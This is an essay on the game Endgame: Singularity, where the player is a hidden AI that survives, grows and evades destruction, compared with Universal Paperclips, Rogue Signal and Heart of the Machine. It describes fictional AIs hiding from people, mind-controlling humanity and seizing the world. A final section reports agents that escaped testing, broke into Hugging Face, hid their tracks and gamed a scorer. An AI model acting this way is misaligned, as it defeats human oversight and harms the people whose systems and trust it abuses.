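In 2007 a player in JWFokker's thread suggested a multiplayer version in which each player would control an AI. The AIs could merge their minds or attack one another with sabotage and viruses. If humans detected one AI, all of them would be in danger, so players would be unwise to risk exposing a rival. The game still has only one AI.

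The AI has to survive because the player loses when it has no bases left. It also has to grow, because the player can only win by researching apotheosis, which takes more computing power than two rented servers can provide. In the story, according to MobyGames' summary of *Endgame*, the AI is motivated by the realisation that humanity would terminate it if people learned of it. Growth is a strange response to that fear because it makes discovery more likely, but an AI that stays small will always be within humanity's reach.

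Humans destroy any base they find. No group studies it, tries to make money from it or asks the AI what it wants. The scientists differ from the covert agencies only in what they notice and how quickly they forget. According to MobyGames, the AI can buy robots to act in the outside world and protect itself. In the detection formula, however, security equipment only makes a base harder to find and can't save it once humans have found it. A player in the 2007 thread imagined humanity finally learning to reach alternate realities and finding a computer there, at the AI's base outside the universe.

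The AI deals with people all the time, but never openly. It does paid jobs, rents servers and uses a fake ID to get a data centre. In 2007 a player asked for an option to contact the humans at some point, but in version 0.30b nothing the player can spend CPU on lets the AI announce itself.

Such an option would change the game a good deal, because secrecy is clearly the best policy only if discovery always means destruction. Suppose humans sometimes agreed to leave an AI in peace if it came forward, and the game counted that as a win. Charlie Nolan intended near-perfect players to win 10% of their games on Impossible difficulty. At that rate, even they would do better to come forward at once if humans accepted the AI more than one time in ten.

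The AI doesn't rule anyone at the end, either. Someone in the thread, again probably the game's maker, wrote that players "don't get to enslave humanity" but that there was "significant research into global scale mindwashing and control". The mind control presumably stops people from noticing the AI. If so, the AI does something monstrous to everyone on Earth, and the effect in the game is a lower chance of detection.

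Some players would have liked the game to include conquest. The player who proposed having several AIs imagined them taking over whole countries until the winner's colour filled the map. In the game itself, humans appear only as four levels of suspicion. The AI uses its wealth to escape, and the player never learns what happens to the people it leaves behind.

### What reviewers and players made of it

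A review on the gaming site Play This Thing, published on 23 April 2008, said that for a player who has mastered the best strategy, the game feels "chillingly like the hyperbolic expansion of computational resources" in a hard take-off. A hard take-off is a hypothetical scenario in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours, before people can respond. In a soft take-off, the same change takes years.

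In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of the AI's computing power takes less time than the one before. In exponential growth, computing power grows in proportion to the amount the AI already has, so it doubles at regular intervals. If the first doubling takes seven days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, never exceeds 14 days, however many doublings there are.

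The game falls between the two. Growth would be roughly exponential if pay and processors stayed fixed, but better-paid jobs and better processors keep shortening the doubling time. The acceleration stops when the AI runs out of things to research or has to wait for construction, so the reviewer's description fits the middle of the game best.

The game has two weaknesses as a model of a hard take-off. First, it is slow, as the AI may spend hundreds of days in hiding and humans can respond throughout. Second, the AI gains vastly more computing power, but the player makes its decisions with the same human judgment throughout and can still forget to leave CPU in the pool late in the game. A real AI that improved itself might get better at planning and at predicting people.

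The reviewer recommended the game as an exercise in "embracing future shock", the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly. The JayIsGames reviewer, writing on 27 July 2008, was more interested in playing as the AI. The reviewer thought the game would remind players of *Uplink*, in which the player is a human hacker, and *Pandemic 2*, in which the player is a disease, but still found the setting fresh. Instead of fighting an overwhelming AI that wants to burn the player and withhold cake (a joke about *Portal*, a puzzle game from the year before), the reviewer wrote, "I can walk a mile in its shoes!" The reviewer also wondered whether the AI would be allowed to coexist with people in the end, a question that never comes up in the game because the AI can't ask them.

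A player similarly wrote on the software page of Linux Mint, a Linux distribution, that singularity literature doesn't normally show the plight of the AI. I think this sympathy for the AI comes largely from the game's rules.

The humans always attack first and the AI cannot fight back, so the player is the weaker side for most of the game.

The complaints were mostly about presentation. The Play This Thing reviewer found the interface uncommunicative, JWFokker had earlier complained about the lack of instructions, and a Linux Mint user wanted more explanation of how to play. Another Linux Mint user found the game hard until they read about the trick of keeping only three or four installations. That user also disliked the open ending and would have preferred a screen announcing that they had won. The game's 2008 ratings were still high, at 4.5 out of 5 on Play This Thing and 4.6 on JayIsGames.

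### Other games in which the player is the AI

Later designers have also cast the player as the AI, but with quite different assumptions. Frank Lantz of New York University released the browser game *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. Arcen Games' *Heart of the Machine* has a release date of 6 March 2026, and Ironspike Studios' *Rogue Signal* came out on 14 November 2026.

| Game | The AI's goal | What limits it | What humans do | How it ends |
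|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Endgame: Singularity* | Survive, grow and escape | Detection, money, computing power, building time | Destroy every base they find | The AI leaves the physical universe |
| *Universal Paperclips* | Make paperclips | Demand, materials, computing power, later its own rebel probes | Supervise it until it overpowers them | The AI has used up all matter, or starts again in another universe |
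| *Heart of the Machine* | Whatever the player decides | Corporate security forces, recurring disasters | Tolerate it and watch, up to a point | Several endings |
| *Rogue Signal* | Spread across the world | Containment and a hunter called the Sentinel | Try to contain it, then resist its rule | The AI holds the whole world and may rule openly |

In *Universal Paperclips* the AI's goal comes from people. Lantz took the idea from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips until nothing else is left. The player begins by clicking a button to make each paperclip, then automates production, plays the stock market and buys out the competition. The AI keeps its supervisors happy with hundreds of millions in cash gifts. When it is ready, it releases a fleet of drones, takes over the Earth and starts turning everything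 on it into paperclips. Finally, it sends self-copying probes to do the same to the universe.

This AI would also resist being switched off, but only because it could then make no more paperclips, whereas the AI in *Endgame: Singularity* values survival in itself. Lantz told *Wired* that a game gives players first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". He connected this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle have any goal. Players already understand wanting to stay alive, which may be why the hidden AI is much easier to like.

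The two games also differ on whether an AI can stay one agent. Some of the paperclip AI's probes undergo "value drift", which means they stop sharing its goal and become Drifters, who grow numerous enough to threaten it. The copies in *Endgame: Singularity* never drift, even on the Moon. Humans are also much less of an obstacle to the paperclip AI. In the same *Wired* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, approved of the lack of "a long, drawn-out fight with the humans". *Endgame: Singularity* consists largely of such a fight, and the humans often win it.

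*Rogue Signal* begins when an AI escapes from the closed environment where its makers were testing it. The AI spreads through 32 regions of a world map, and the player chooses among 59 upgrades. The player starts by picking one of three kinds of AI, including a fast, loud Worm and a silent Ghost, and so decides whether to rush or lie low, the two strategies people argued about in the 2007 thread. The Sentinel starts hunting the AI only after the world learns about it, so discovery makes this game harder but doesn't end it.

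An update within days of release let the AI govern the regions it dominates. It can impose one of four regimes on a region (Harvest, Fortify, Propaganda or Militarize) and seize six global systems, including finance, power and defence. If it takes the whole world, it may reveal itself and try to keep control as resistance grows. This is close to the conquest that the 2007 player had imagined, and it means that humans still matter in the game after the AI has beaten them.

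The humans in *Heart of the Machine* know about the AI and let it carry on. According to PC Gamer, the corporation that released it wants to see what it becomes and whether it can make money from it. The magazine's reviewer sent androids to kill slumlords and moved the tenants into free public housing. The AI can also raise its intelligence by wiring up thousands of human brains, with or without people's consent. In *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)* (Garst, 2025), designer Chris McElligott Park said the ultimate goal was to find a purpose. He said players could try to build a perfect society but usually killed everyone because that was easier. The player can't lose permanently, because an AI that dies in one timeline wakes up in another.

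Park also explained how anyone knows that the AI is sentient: "it's you, the player". In all these games, the AI has human motives because a human is playing it, and the designers can only decide which of those motives the rules reward.

Of the developers discussed here, only awarewolfgames acknowledges a debt to *Endgame: Singularity*. The credits of its first game, a short strategy game for Windows called *rogue subroutine*, name the older game as the "inspiration for this homage". The AI wants to survive and evolve, but human detection limits it. As in the original, the player builds hidden bases, adds computing power and researches technologies. The player can also disrupt the humans' search. One commenter found it tedious to keep building new clusters, especially because they get knocked down, and players can lose bases in the original too.

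In TechRadar's *Imagine AI agents like Meta Muse and OpenAI's Dots*, a six-question quiz from October 2026, readers take the human side and try to stop AI agents that are on the loose. Nobody plays the humans in *Endgame: Singularity*, so no player can choose a better strategy for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *OpenAI's Models Hacked Into Another Company's System On Their Own*, an article for the games site Kotaku, Shepard (2026) remarked that half of post-apocalyptic science fiction starts with an AI going rogue. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning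 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

As in the game, nobody had told the agents in this attack to break in, they used other people's computers without permission, and some tried to cover their tracks. But OpenAI had built them on purpose and given them a task, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. In that respect they were closer to the paperclip AI. The concealment that Wijk and colleagues saw was meant to fool the scorer, not humans. There were also many agents, while the game has a single AI. They shared out work, sometimes came into conflict, and in some cases wrecked their own runs to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Hugging Face cut off their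 access, as the humans in the game would have done, but OpenAI then let outsiders study what the agents had written. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whereas in the game the alarm after a discovery wears off.
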